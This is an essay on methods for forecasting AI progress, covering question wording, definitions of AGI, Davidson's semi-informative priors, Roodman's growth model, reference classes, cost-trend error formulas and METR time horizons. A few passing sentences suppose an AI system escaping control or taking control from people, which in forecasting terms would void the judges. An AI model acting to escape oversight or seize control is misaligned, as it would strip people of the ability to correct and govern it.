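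Making a forecast more precise can make it less relevant, a tradeoff between rigour and relevance that Tetlock (2015) described in *Edge Master Class 2015*. Policymakers want to know whether the eurozone is stable, but a tournament can only score something like the yield on Spanish bonds, which by itself is weak evidence about the eurozone's stability.

### Choosing what to measure

A forecaster must first choose whether to forecast a technology's capability or its adoption. Capability usually comes earlier, and it matters more to someone worried about what an AI system could do if it escaped control. Adoption leaves better evidence, such as sales and employment figures, but it depends on prices, laws and public opinion. A forecast of adoption may fail because a regulator blocked the technology, even if the forecaster was right about the engineering.

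Capability still needs evidence, which can be a demonstration or a product on sale. A developer can rehearse a demonstration, show the best of many attempts and keep outsiders away from the system. Thousands of customers can test a product, but a company may use its most capable system internally for months before selling it, or decide it is too dangerous to sell. A demonstration in front of independent testers is therefore better for early warning.

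Forecasters also have to decide how to express time. If someone names 2045 and the event happens in 2043, a judge needs a margin of error, such as the one in Fye's scoring rule, to decide whether the forecast was right. A probability that the event will happen by a given date needs no margin and can be given a Brier score. But "by 2030" could still mean before the year begins or before it ends, so the question should give an exact date.

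Forecasts of quantities have the same problem. In 1987 a forecaster expected 52.0% of German women aged 15 to 64 to be registered as employed in 1990. If the actual figure had been 52.3%, a strict judge would have called the forecast wrong, even though it would have been excellent. Forecasters can avoid this by giving a range, such as 27 to 29 miles per gallon for fuel economy, and saying how likely the outcome is to fall inside it.

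### Letting people decide

When an event has no natural measure, a forecaster can name people to judge whether it happened. Open Philanthropy calls this the "human judge" approach. The forecaster writes down the imprecise claim, adds examples of what would and would not satisfy it, and predicts the judges' verdict.

One example is a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus about whether two groups of inventors would produce "fairly convincing evidence" by the end of 2018 that their low-energy nuclear devices generated substantial excess heat. The rules defined "fairly convincing" as more than 50% credence and named Huw Price and Carl Shulman, who had a bet with each other on the matter, to settle the question. If they disagreed, a majority of three named physicists would decide.

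Almost any claim can become a forecasting question if a panel of judges will later rule on it. But forecasters must then also predict how the judges will think, and allow for the chance that they will be unwilling or unable to answer. Good judges may also be expensive. Still, a panel, unlike a fixed threshold, can take account of things that nobody foresaw when writing the question. Tetlock suggested using panels alongside precise questions. His forecasters might predict, for instance, whether a panel of Russia specialists would conclude at the end of 2016 that the country had become more aggressive over the year.

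When a forecast doesn't name a judge, loose wording can go unnoticed. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. If AI checked a few cases for a human proof, or suggested one lemma, someone would have to decide whether that help was substantial.

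Experts on the same panel estimated what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that a "rapid" scenario best matched the state of AI. The average answer was 23%. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, first published such figures as if they were probabilities of the scenarios, and changed the wording after readers objected. The same answer can reflect very different beliefs. An expert who is certain that 23 panelists in 100 will choose the scenario answers 23%, and so does one who sees a 23% chance that all of them will choose it and a 77% chance that none will. The first expert thinks it is impossible that most of the panel will choose the scenario, while the second gives that a 23% chance.

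### Four definitions of the AI milestone

Transformative AI is defined by its effects. This keeps attention on what planners care about, but it makes its arrival hard to date, even for someone who could see the future, just as historians still argue about when the industrial revolution began. Researchers have therefore tried to define it numerically. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) sets the threshold at AI that replaces people in at least half of economically useful work. Its survey asked when AI could feasibly do a given share of the tasks that people do for pay, whether or not employers would use it. Anyone judging those forecasts would need to know whether to measure that share by number of tasks, hours or wages. Small changes in wording also matter, since an earlier survey that the paper describes got medians of 45 and 120 years from two nearly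 equivalent questions.

Another version uses economic growth. The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, asked participants about transformative AI in a follow-up survey. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the definition, which requires world output in some year to exceed 115% of the highest output in any earlier full year. Comparing with the previous peak excludes recoveries, such as a 25% rise after a 20% fall, which only returns output to its earlier level. But the definition doesn't mention AI, so a boom with another cause would count, even if AI had not improved since late 2026. The definition could also miss large effects of AI. Today's systems could transform science or warfare while growth stayed at 3%, and a system might take control from people before a boom appeared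 in economic statistics.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a narrower milestone, the Automated Coder, which it defines as the point at which a company developing advanced AI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This milestone bears directly on how fast AI might improve itself, and it refers to one kind of work at a few companies. But no company faces that choice, so the clairvoyant could search every newspaper and still not know whether the milestone had been reached.

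The definition can also be met too early. Suppose that engineers working with AI produce 100 units of software a month, engineers alone produce 20, and AI alone produces 30. The company would rather lose its engineers than its AI, even though losing the engineers would cut its output by 70%. AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories in late 2026, so a company could plausibly reach this position while its engineers were still indispensable. Conversely, a company might keep its engineers for their knowledge of customers or security long after AI could do all their programming.

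The most detailed of these definitions belongs to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, sets out the criteria. A single system must be able to do four things:

- Pass a two-hour Turing test, exchanging text, images and audio with judges who are trying to unmask the computer.
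- Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, when given suitable robotic equipment and instructions written for people.
- Score at least 75% on every subject, and 90% on average, in a large set of questions from many fields compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues.
- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a collection called APPS, with one answer per problem.

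The system must also be "unified", which is meant to exclude a bundle of specialised programs. For example, it should be able to explain its reasoning on a question or name the parts of the car as it works. The question resolves when someone demonstrates all four abilities, when developers state confidently and credibly that an existing system has them, or when a committee votes that one does, whichever comes first. The committee consists of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses. The question stays open until December 2199, so he may not be alive to vote.

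A language model of late 2026 joined to a good robot controller might pass all four tests and still be unable to hold a job for a year. A company could even resolve the question without a public test, because the developers' word is enough. One worried trader on Manifold opened a market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, which put a 76% chance on the system that resolves the question falling short of what he would call artificial general intelligence (AGI), though very few people had traded in it. A very capable system could also fail the tests. Judges could identify it as a machine in a minute by requesting something that its developer has trained it to refuse, and a system that could do every office job would fail if no robot could put the car together.

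The 2022 tournament included a similar question, but replaced the car requirement with one to learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in at most 100 hours of play. A developer whose system runs a laboratory may see no reason to teach it an old video game, so AI could reach the milestone without anyone recording it.

Another question in the same tournament was whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by 2030, 2050 or 2100 that AGI exists. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities for 2030 as 1% from superforecasters and 9% from AI experts. A clairvoyant could answer this question easily, because Bostrom either makes the statement or doesn't. Bostrom could also take into account abilities nobody had thought of in 2022. But he might call the language models of late 2026 AGI because they can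 discuss almost anything, although they fall well short of what most forecasters had in mind. Or he might consider the term useless and never affirm it, however capable AI became. He was born in 1973, so a question that runs to 2100 also needs someone to replace him as judge.

Hadshar's figures show that participants in the tournament did not treat these milestones as interchangeable.

| Milestone | Superforecasters | AI experts |
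|---|---|---|
| One system passes the four tests, including the Atari game (median year) | 2060 | 2046 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or changes the world as much, by 2070 | 13% | 20% |
| World output exceeds 115% of its previous peak by 2070 | 3.8% | 15% |

The last two rows come from the follow-up survey, which offered no reward for accuracy, and only five AI experts answered the question about Bostrom. Even so, quoting the first row as the date of transformative AI would badly misrepresent the superforecasters, because most of them thought the economic boom very unlikely even ten years after their median date for the tests.

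### From a vague claim to a question

Suppose someone says that AI will soon be able to run a company. The forecaster first has to decide why this matters. If the worry is that AI could pursue complicated goals in the world without human help, the question should be about capability, and a few well-documented cases are enough to confirm the forecast.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Question | By the end of 31 December 2045 (UTC), will AI systems have run at least three companies for twelve consecutive months each without human management? |
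| What counts as a company | It earned at least $10 million in those months, in 2026 US dollars adjusted by the US consumer price index, from at least 100 customers with no ties to its owners or the AI's developer. Income from trading financial assets does not count. |
| What counts as running it | AI systems made every decision about products, prices, staff, contracts and spending. People could do physical work and sign documents where the law required it, but nobody directed or overruled the AI. |
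| Source | For each company, a public report by an independent auditor confirming both conditions. |
| Fallback judge | If a report is missing or disputed, three judges decide by majority before the end of 2046. The heads of the American, British and Indian national academies of engineering each appoint one. |
| No verdict | If the judges cannot or will not decide, the question is void and nobody receives a score. |

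The judges are identified by office rather than by name, because particular people may die or lose interest within twenty years. The forecaster can then state a probability, say 30%, and a stranger can score it in 2046.

The last row needs care when the subject is existential risk, because the question becomes void if AI has destroyed the academies or killed the judges, and those are the cases that matter most. The 30% therefore has to mean the chance of a yes given that someone is left to judge, and the forecaster should state the chance of no verdict separately.

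A good way to find the remaining faults in the wording is to look for ways to cheat it. Three nearly identical online shops that resell the same goods could meet every condition, and few people would be impressed. The forecaster could prevent this by requiring the companies to be in different industries. A law that forbids AI management is harder to deal with, because the answer would be no however capable the systems were. Dropping the requirement for real companies would solve that problem but lose the best evidence of ability.

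Tetlock handles this kind of problem by asking several small questions that together bear on a large one. A second question here might be whether an AI system can manage a realistic simulated firm for a year as well as experienced managers do. Suppose the forecaster thinks the system has an 80% chance of succeeding in the simulation if AI really can run companies, and a 20% chance if it can't. Success is then four times as likely if AI can run companies, so a forecaster who started with a 20% chance that it can, or odds of one to four, should move to even odds after seeing the system succeed.

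In a discussion with Tetlock, the political scientist Margaret Levi objected that separate events may not together establish the large conclusion. Tetlock agreed, and claimed only that they shift its probability. Her objection is most serious when the questions overlap. Success in five similar simulations is much weaker evidence than five independent successes, so a forecaster who multiplied the odds by four each time, going from 20% to more than 99%, would be overconfident.

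## Starting from base rates when the event has never happened

A forecaster who has settled the wording of a question still needs a starting probability. Past cases supply a base rate for an election or a drug trial. But nobody has yet built a machine that can do everything people can do, so the success rate so far is zero. Taking that rate literally would mean calling the event impossible, and the same reasoning would have ruled out powered flight in 1902.

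### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumed at the outset that every value between 0 and 1 was equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* trials, his rule of succession gives a chance of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next trial succeeds. This is the success rate after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. An event that has not happened in any of *n* trials therefore has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next one.

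Davidson (2021) applied this rule to AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Researchers usually date the field from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so he counted 64 failed years by 2020. The rule then gives a chance of 1/66 for the next year. The chance of failing in all of the next sixteen years is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore 16/81, or about 20%.

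Davidson rejected this figure for two reasons. In 1956, before any failures, the rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI within one year and 91% within ten. Anyone who knew how long ambitious research usually takes would have thought that absurd, and a forecast that starts much too high stays too high after 64 failures. The forecast also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. The chance of success in the first ten years is 83% with one trial every two years and 99% with one trial a month.

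### Semi-informative priors

Davidson kept Laplace's method but let the forecaster set its inputs, using common sense and comparisons with other technologies. He called the result a semi-informative prior. It requires four choices:

1. A start date. Failures before this date do not count. Davidson mostly used 1956.
2. A unit of trial. The simplest is a calendar year.
3. A first-trial probability, written 1/*N*. This is the chance that a sensible person would have given, at the start, to success on the first trial. Laplace's rule fixes *N* at 2.
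4. A speed of learning. Davidson set this with a number of imaginary past successes, *v*. The smaller *v* is, the faster each failure lowers the forecast.

After *n* failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(*N* + *n*/*v*). Davidson preferred values of *v* between 0.5 and 1. When *v* = 1, the formula becomes 1/(*N* + *n*).

Suppose *N* is 300. After 64 failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/364. The chance of failing for sixteen years in a row is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, which simplifies to 363/379, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 1 − 363/379, about 4%. The chance by 2100, after eighty years, is 1 − 363/443, about 18%.

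| First-trial probability | Year by which AGI had even odds, as seen from 1956 | AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020 | AGI by 2100, as seen from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 2005 | 12% | 41% |
| 1/100 | 2055 | 8.9% | 33% |
| 1/300 | 2255 | 4.2% | 18% |
| 1/1000 | 2955 | 1.5% | 7% |

When *N* = 300, 64 years of failure lower the annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, because someone who already expected a long wait learns little from those years. In this model, decades of failure are therefore a weak reason to expect AI researchers to keep failing, though people often cite them as one. A forecast well below 5% for 2036 has to come mainly from a belief that AGI already looked centuries away in 1956.

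The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on *N*, and Davidson used four reference classes to choose it. He gave most weight to ambitious technologies that an established scientific field was explicitly trying to build. The eleven successes he listed took a median of 75 years. To allow for failures missing from the list, he settled on a 25% chance of success within a century, which corresponds to *N* = 300. The second class was developments that transformed work and society, which are so rare that he put the first-trial probability below 1/130. The third was high-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020. If all of them had a high annual chance of success, the model would predict implausibly many breakthroughs, so he capped the figure at 1/100. The fourth was notable mathematical conjectures, which mathematicians had solved at a rate of about one in 170 per year,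 but he doubted that proving a theorem was much like building AGI.

He thought all four arguments were fairly weak, favoured a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, and said others could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. The start date matters much less. With *N* = 300, moving it to 2000 raises the forecast for 2036 only from 4.2% to 4.8%.

### Counting effort instead of years

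A year in which ten thousand people work on a problem offers more chances of success than a year in which fifty do, so Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI, rather than as a calendar year. Research in the United States had typically grown by about 4.3% a year, and he chose the first-trial probability so that a field growing at that rate would get the same forecast under either definition. He estimated that AI research was growing by about 11% a year, which produces about two and a half times as many trials as typical growth would. The 64 years of failure count as about 159 years of typical growth, and the next sixteen as about 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, twice the earlier figure.

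His other definition of a trial was a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop a single AI system. That amount was growing far faster than the number of researchers, so a great many trials would occur before 2036. The resulting probability depended on how much developers would spend on their largest system by then and on rough comparisons with the computation in brains and in evolution. He tried spending levels of $100 million and $100 billion, and his central estimate was 15%.

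Davidson averaged over these versions, with a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His low and high estimates for 2036 were 1% and 18%. He also calculated that the 8% estimate would fall to 4.6% if 2025 ended without AGI, as it did.

A reader commenting on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a LessWrong explanation of the model, objected that AI research has no clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson had anticipated part of this, showing that the model amounts to a probability distribution over the total time or effort AGI will take, which a forecaster can accept without believing in literal trials. He also tried versions in which AGI requires several separate achievements, so that success in the early years is very unlikely. If the chance of success within the first century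 stays at 25%, the forecast for 2036 rises slightly, to between 5% and 7%. The shape of the model therefore matters less than the reader feared. But the objection to the first-trial probability stands, because no data determine that probability, and a tenfold change in it can change the forecast almost tenfold.

### How often technologies jump ahead

Davidson's model concerns when AGI arrives. A planner also needs to know whether it might arrive abruptly, far ahead of the trend, and history offers more cases for answering that question. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which continued until 2020, Katja Grace and her colleagues measured how many years of progress past inventions had delivered at once. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new machine reaches 800, it has delivered a hundred years of progress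 in five, a jump of 95 years. The team called a jump large if it was at least a hundred years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the break unmistakable.

The team collected about ninety suggestions, according to a methodology page that AI Impacts (2019) published, partly by asking people on Facebook and Quora. It then studied 38 trends. Twelve of them contained a large, robust jump, and ten events were responsible:

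- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first two transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, a German cannon of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the intercontinental ballistic missile
- a superconductor that worked at a much higher temperature than earlier ones

Several of these technologies had to cross a threshold before they could affect a record. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until their range reached about 1,600 miles, and by then they were roughly four times as fast as the best liners. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, pointed out that someone watching the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump that the ballistic missile caused. She also found that jumps were much more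 common in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in measures closer to its overall value. Nuclear weapons, for example, released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, but were not clearly cheaper for the same destruction. Jumps also often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Of fifteen trends whose growth changed sharply, fourteen had a jump at the same time as at least one such change.

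On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust jump, or about 2% over twenty years. This is closer to an upper bound than an estimate, because the team deliberately looked for trends that had jumped. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate and quicker check of fifty technologies, estimated that about four of them would show a large, robust jump, which may be too many. Neither of the two AI trends that Grace's team examined, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, had a jump of even ten years.

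These figures are a good reason to doubt that AI will leap a century ahead of its trend, but a much weaker reason to expect a slow transition, because the team measured jumps against the previous rate of progress. If a quantity doubles every year, a century of progress multiplies it by 2¹⁰⁰, so AI could go from harmless to dangerous within two years without any break in the trend.

### Extrapolating the world economy

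The largest-scale version of this approach uses all of economic history as evidence. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) fits a model to estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Over that period, gross world product rose from $1.6 billion (4 million people living on $400 each) to about $74 trillion, in 1990 dollars. On average, the larger the economy became, the faster it grew. Roodman's explanation is that a richer world can invest more in new technology, which everyone can then use to produce more.

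Leaving out random shocks, which his full model includes, the growth rate of output *Y* depends on its level:

growth rate of *Y* = *s* × *Y*ᴮ

If *B* is zero, growth is exponential. If *B* is greater than zero, each doubling is quicker than the last, and output becomes infinite at a finite date. Roodman put *B* at about 0.55 in a comment on Ben Garfinkel's forum post *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*. At that value, each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, so the next doubling would take thirteen years, the one after it nine, and output would become infinite by about 2060. Roodman's fitted model gives an earlier median, 2047, because output has recently grown more slowly than the fitted curve implies. The 95% range is sixteen years either way.

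Roodman took the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could soar or collapse, though he did not expect infinite output. He considered AI the most plausible cause of an explosion. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026) still gives 2047 as the median.

The main weakness is that the model treats twelve thousand years as a single process, and it fits worst around the kind of change planners want to predict. When Roodman gave it only the data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of its forecasts. It underestimated growth again in 1870 and 1913, and it has overestimated growth since 1990. The sixteen-year range does not account for the possibility that the model is wrong, and the figures for ancient output are partly guesswork. An earlier extrapolation of this kind has failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster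 and colleagues projected, tongue in cheek, that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

Garfinkel tested the hypothesis that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy, which means *B* = 1, and rejected it. Roodman replied that any *B* above zero leads to the same explosion. He is right about the mathematics, but the history may also fit a few separate bursts of growth with steadier periods between them. If so, the curve is little help in predicting when the next burst will come. Karnofsky judged in *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes, that accelerating growth fits the data reasonably well, though ambiguously.

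### Choosing the reference class

Any event belongs to many reference classes, and people who disagree about AI often disagree about which one to use. Sceptics tend to group a new AI forecast with old ones that failed, such as the 1964 expectation of high-IQ machines by 2000. Those failures are a good reason to distrust confident forecasters, but they are a poor guide to how difficult AGI is. Every AGI forecast whose date has passed has failed, but the same is true of any technology before someone builds it. Thirty failed forecasts are also not thirty independent pieces of evidence, since many forecasters made the same mistake at the same time.

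Economists more often compare AI with general-purpose technologies such as steam power, electricity and computers. *AI and the Economy* (2026) finds that AI has the three marks of such a technology: many industries can use it, it keeps improving, and it makes other inventions possible. The comparison suggests a slow and moderate effect. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that productivity may stagnate or even fall for a long time while firms reorganise around the new technology, and that models of AI as ordinary automation leave little room for faster growth. *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) argues, however, that AI is spreading through almost every industry at once, whereas the agricultural and industrial revolutions began in particular sectors and regions. More importantly, if AI can do research, it differs from electricity in the ability that matters most for explosive growth.

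The choice has large consequences. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists published views of AI's economic effect, ranging from a gain of about 0.12% a year to growth of 30% a year.

People who expect the higher figures usually compare AI with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Two transitions in twelve thousand years, or one per six thousand, gives a chance of about 0.3% over sixteen years. Davidson used the same two events but measured technological progress instead of years, so a modern year counts for far more than an ancient one. His ceiling of 1/130 a year allows up to 12% over sixteen years. Predicted dates also differ widely. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, also modelled growth since 10,000 BCE and expected a shift to a much faster mode around 2150, a century later than Roodman's median. The reference classes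 overlap too. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) describes AI as a general-purpose technology in the same passage that likens it to the Industrial Revolution, and steam power belongs in both classes.

Part of the dispute over reference classes disappears once the question is precise. Old AI forecasts are evidence about how far to trust a forecaster. The goals of research fields are evidence about when AGI will exist, and general-purpose technologies and growth transitions are evidence about what it will do to the economy. Forecasters still have to choose among classes within each question, and the best way to avoid choosing one for the answer it gives is to write down several, with weights, before calculating anything. If the results are 1% and 18%, as Davidson's low and high estimates are, the honest starting point is that range.

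### Using a base rate alongside direct evidence

Davidson left out all evidence about what AI systems can do. He asked what someone should believe if they had been isolated since 1956 and had heard each year only how much effort went into AI and that AGI had not arrived. That person's probability of AGI by 2036 falls from 8% in 2020 to 4.6% at the end of 2025. Meanwhile, AI came to write most of the code at the leading laboratories. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that expert surveys, prediction markets and models built on computing trends had all moved towards earlier dates. Because the isolated person's forecast falls even as AI systems improve, it should not be anyone's final answer. Davidson wrote that the method is of little use when the evidence it excludes is reliable, just as nobody needs a base rate for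 the next iPhone once Apple has announced the release date.

A base rate can still show how strong the direct evidence has to be. A probability of 4.6% is odds of about 1 to 21. If a forecaster judges that the progress seen so far is twenty times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 as if it will not, the forecast rises to 49%. To reach 90%, the forecaster would have to defend a ratio of almost 190 instead of twenty. With a ratio of twenty, Davidson's low figure of 1% rises to 17%, and his high figure of 18% rises to 81%. Two people can therefore agree about everything AI has done and still make very different forecasts. They can use this calculation to find out whether they disagree about the evidence or about the starting point.

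A forecaster should not count the same fact twice. Davidson's version that treats computation as the trial already includes the rapid growth of computation, so the forecaster can treat what AI systems turned out to be able to do with that computation as new evidence, but not the growth itself.

The outside view is also useful if current progress stops. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) contrasts Davidson's outside view, which starts from comparable cases, with the inside view of his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who modelled how AI might actually develop. Cotra's 2020 median for transformative AI was 2052, and two years later she moved it to 2040. Inside views can be updated on news in this way, but they depend on the assumed route to AGI being open. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance that present methods will stall short of AGI. The speed at which those methods are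 improving is little help in forecasting the decades after a stall. For those decades, the forecaster can use the calendar-year model with *N* = 300, which gives about a 17% chance of AGI by 2100 when updated for failure up to the end of 2026. The overall chance that present methods stall and AGI has still not arrived by 2100 is then about 21%. The forecaster might reasonably lower that figure, because researchers who had come so close would have less left to discover than those who met at Dartmouth in 1956.

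## Extrapolating technological trends and their margins of error

Trend extrapolation uses the evidence that Davidson left out. A forecaster picks a quantity that has changed steadily for years, such as the price of solar panels or the length of task an AI system can finish, and assumes it will keep changing at about the same rate. Estimating how far the future is likely to depart from the trend is harder than extending it, but researchers have measured this for the costs of ordinary technologies, so trend extrapolation is one of the few forecasting methods with a known margin of error.

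### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, who later ran the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Forecasters now use "Moore's law" for any technology whose cost falls by a steady percentage each year:

cost after *t* years = starting cost × exp(μ*t*)

Here μ is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of the cost. If μ is −0.10, the cost falls by about 10% a year.

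Wright's law ties cost to experience instead of time. In 1936 Theodore Wright found that the cost of building an aeroplane of a given design fell as a power of the number already built:

cost of a unit = cost of the first unit × *x*⁻ʷ

Here *x* is cumulative production. Each doubling of *x* multiplies the cost by 2⁻ʷ, so if *w* is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright studied only improvements in how a fixed design is manufactured. Forecasters often apply his law to technologies whose designs keep changing.

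Wright's law and Moore's law imply different policies. If Wright's law is correct, a government can speed up progress by placing orders. But past data rarely show which law is correct, because both predict the same costs whenever cumulative production grows by a steady percentage. If cumulative production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts costs by 20%, costs fall by about 11% every year, a constant yearly rate like the one Moore's law predicts.

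Béla Nagy and colleagues compared the laws in 2013 by hindcasting, which means forecasting from the data available at a past date and checking the result against what happened. Across 62 technologies, Wright's law forecast best and Moore's law was "not far behind" (quoted in *Technological Parasitism*, 2019). A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that the two laws usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. A forecaster without production figures therefore loses little accuracy by using time alone, as long as production keeps growing at its usual pace.

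### How far costs stray from the line

Nagy's team fitted a straight line to the logarithms of past costs and treated each departure from it as temporary. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, assumed instead that each year's surprise shifts the cost permanently. If *y* is the logarithm of the cost, then

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ

where *n*ₜ is a random shock with an average of zero and a standard deviation of *K*. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. If *K* is 0.15, the cost in a typical year moves about 15% more or less than the trend predicts. To make a forecast, one needs only a list of past costs:

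1. Take the last *m* yearly changes in *y*. Their average is the estimated drift.
2. Measure how widely those changes scatter around their average. This gives *K*.
3. To forecast τ years ahead, add τ times the drift to the latest value of *y*.
4. The variance of the error in *y* is then *K*²(τ + τ²/*m*).

The τ in the brackets comes from future shocks, which add up every year. The τ²/*m* comes from not knowing the true drift. The drift estimate is an average of *m* noisy changes, so its variance is *K*²/*m*. Any error in it repeats every year, so after τ years the resulting variance is τ² times as large. Once the horizon is longer than the record, the error in the drift adds more variance than the shocks do.

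Suppose *K* is 0.15 and *m* is 20. At ten years, the variance is 0.0225 × (10 + 5), the standard deviation is 0.58, and exp(0.58) is about 1.8. The actual cost therefore has roughly a two-in-three chance of falling within a factor of 1.8 of the forecast. At thirty years, the factor is 3.7. Both figures are slightly too small, because *K* is an estimate. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by multiplying the expected squared error by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), which adds 12% here, and by using Student's *t* distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal.

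A bigger correction is needed because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond let each year's change include a fraction θ of the previous year's shock. The variance becomes *K*²*A*/(1 + θ²), where

*A* = −2θ + (1 + 2(*m* − 1)θ/*m* + θ²)(τ + τ²/*m*)

When θ is zero, this reduces to the simpler formula. They found that θ = 0.63 matched the errors in their data. The table applies both versions to a product that costs $100 today and has been getting about 10% cheaper each year.

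| Years ahead | Central forecast | One standard deviation, independent shocks | One standard deviation, correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $37 | factor of 1.8 ($21 to $66) | factor of 2.2 ($17 to $80) |
| 30 | $5 | factor of 3.7 ($1.40 to $18) | factor of 5.8 ($0.85 to $29) |

With correlated shocks, the chance that the product has not become cheaper is about 10% after ten years and 4% after thirty. A longer forecast is therefore more likely to get the direction of the trend right, even though its price estimate is less certain.

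People who plan around a date need the error in years, which is the error in *y* divided by the yearly drift. For this product, one standard deviation at ten years equals almost eight years of progress. Transistor costs fell much faster, with a drift of −0.50 and a *K* of 0.24, and the same calculation gives an error of only two and a half years. This is consistent with old forecasts having been more accurate for information technology.

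### Testing the formula on the past

Farmer and Lafond began with cost records for 66 technologies, most of them chemicals, and kept the 53 that had clearly improved. For every possible past year, they estimated the drift from only the five latest changes up to then and forecast the cost in each later year, up to twenty years ahead, which produced 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon at the rate the formula predicted. The version with independent shocks underestimated the squared errors by about half, and statistical tests firmly rejected it. With θ at 0.63, the formula matched the errors at nearly every horizon from one year to twenty.

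They chose that value of θ to fit the same errors, so the match in overall size is expected, but a single value could easily have failed to fit all twenty horizons. Forecasts also improved with longer records, up to sixteen years, the longest the team could test properly. If the underlying rates of progress had changed often, older data would have made the forecasts worse.

Some features of the test make the method look more accurate than it would have been in practice. The team decided which technologies were improving by looking at their whole records, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. One of the thirteen it dropped was nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen by about 13% a year. A planner in the 1960s would hardly have known to leave it out. (Experts also underestimated American nuclear costs by roughly a factor of three for decades.) In forecasts more than eleven years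 ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted. The test stopped at twenty years, so the thirty-year row in the table depends on the formula continuing to hold.

As a demonstration, Farmer and Lafond forecast the price of solar modules from 33 years of data. They expected it to keep falling by about 10% a year and gave a 5% chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. Few AI forecasts come with a margin of error that someone has checked in this way.

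### The METR time horizon

AI capability has no natural unit like dollars per watt, so METR measures tasks by how long they take people. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes how researchers time skilled people on tasks that last from a few seconds to many hours, then give an AI system the same tasks and estimate how its chance of success falls as the human time rises. The METR time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. If a system succeeds on 80% of fifteen-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks, its METR time horizon is one hour. The system may finish one-hour tasks in minutes, but it would fail at about half of them, so nobody could safely hand it all their one-hour jobs.

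In March 2025 METR published results for thirteen models on 170 tasks, most of them in programming, cybersecurity and machine learning. Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reports that GPT-2 (2019) failed every task that took people more than a minute, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a METR time horizon of 59 minutes. The time horizon had doubled about every seven months. METR calculated that if this continued, it would reach a month of human work (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

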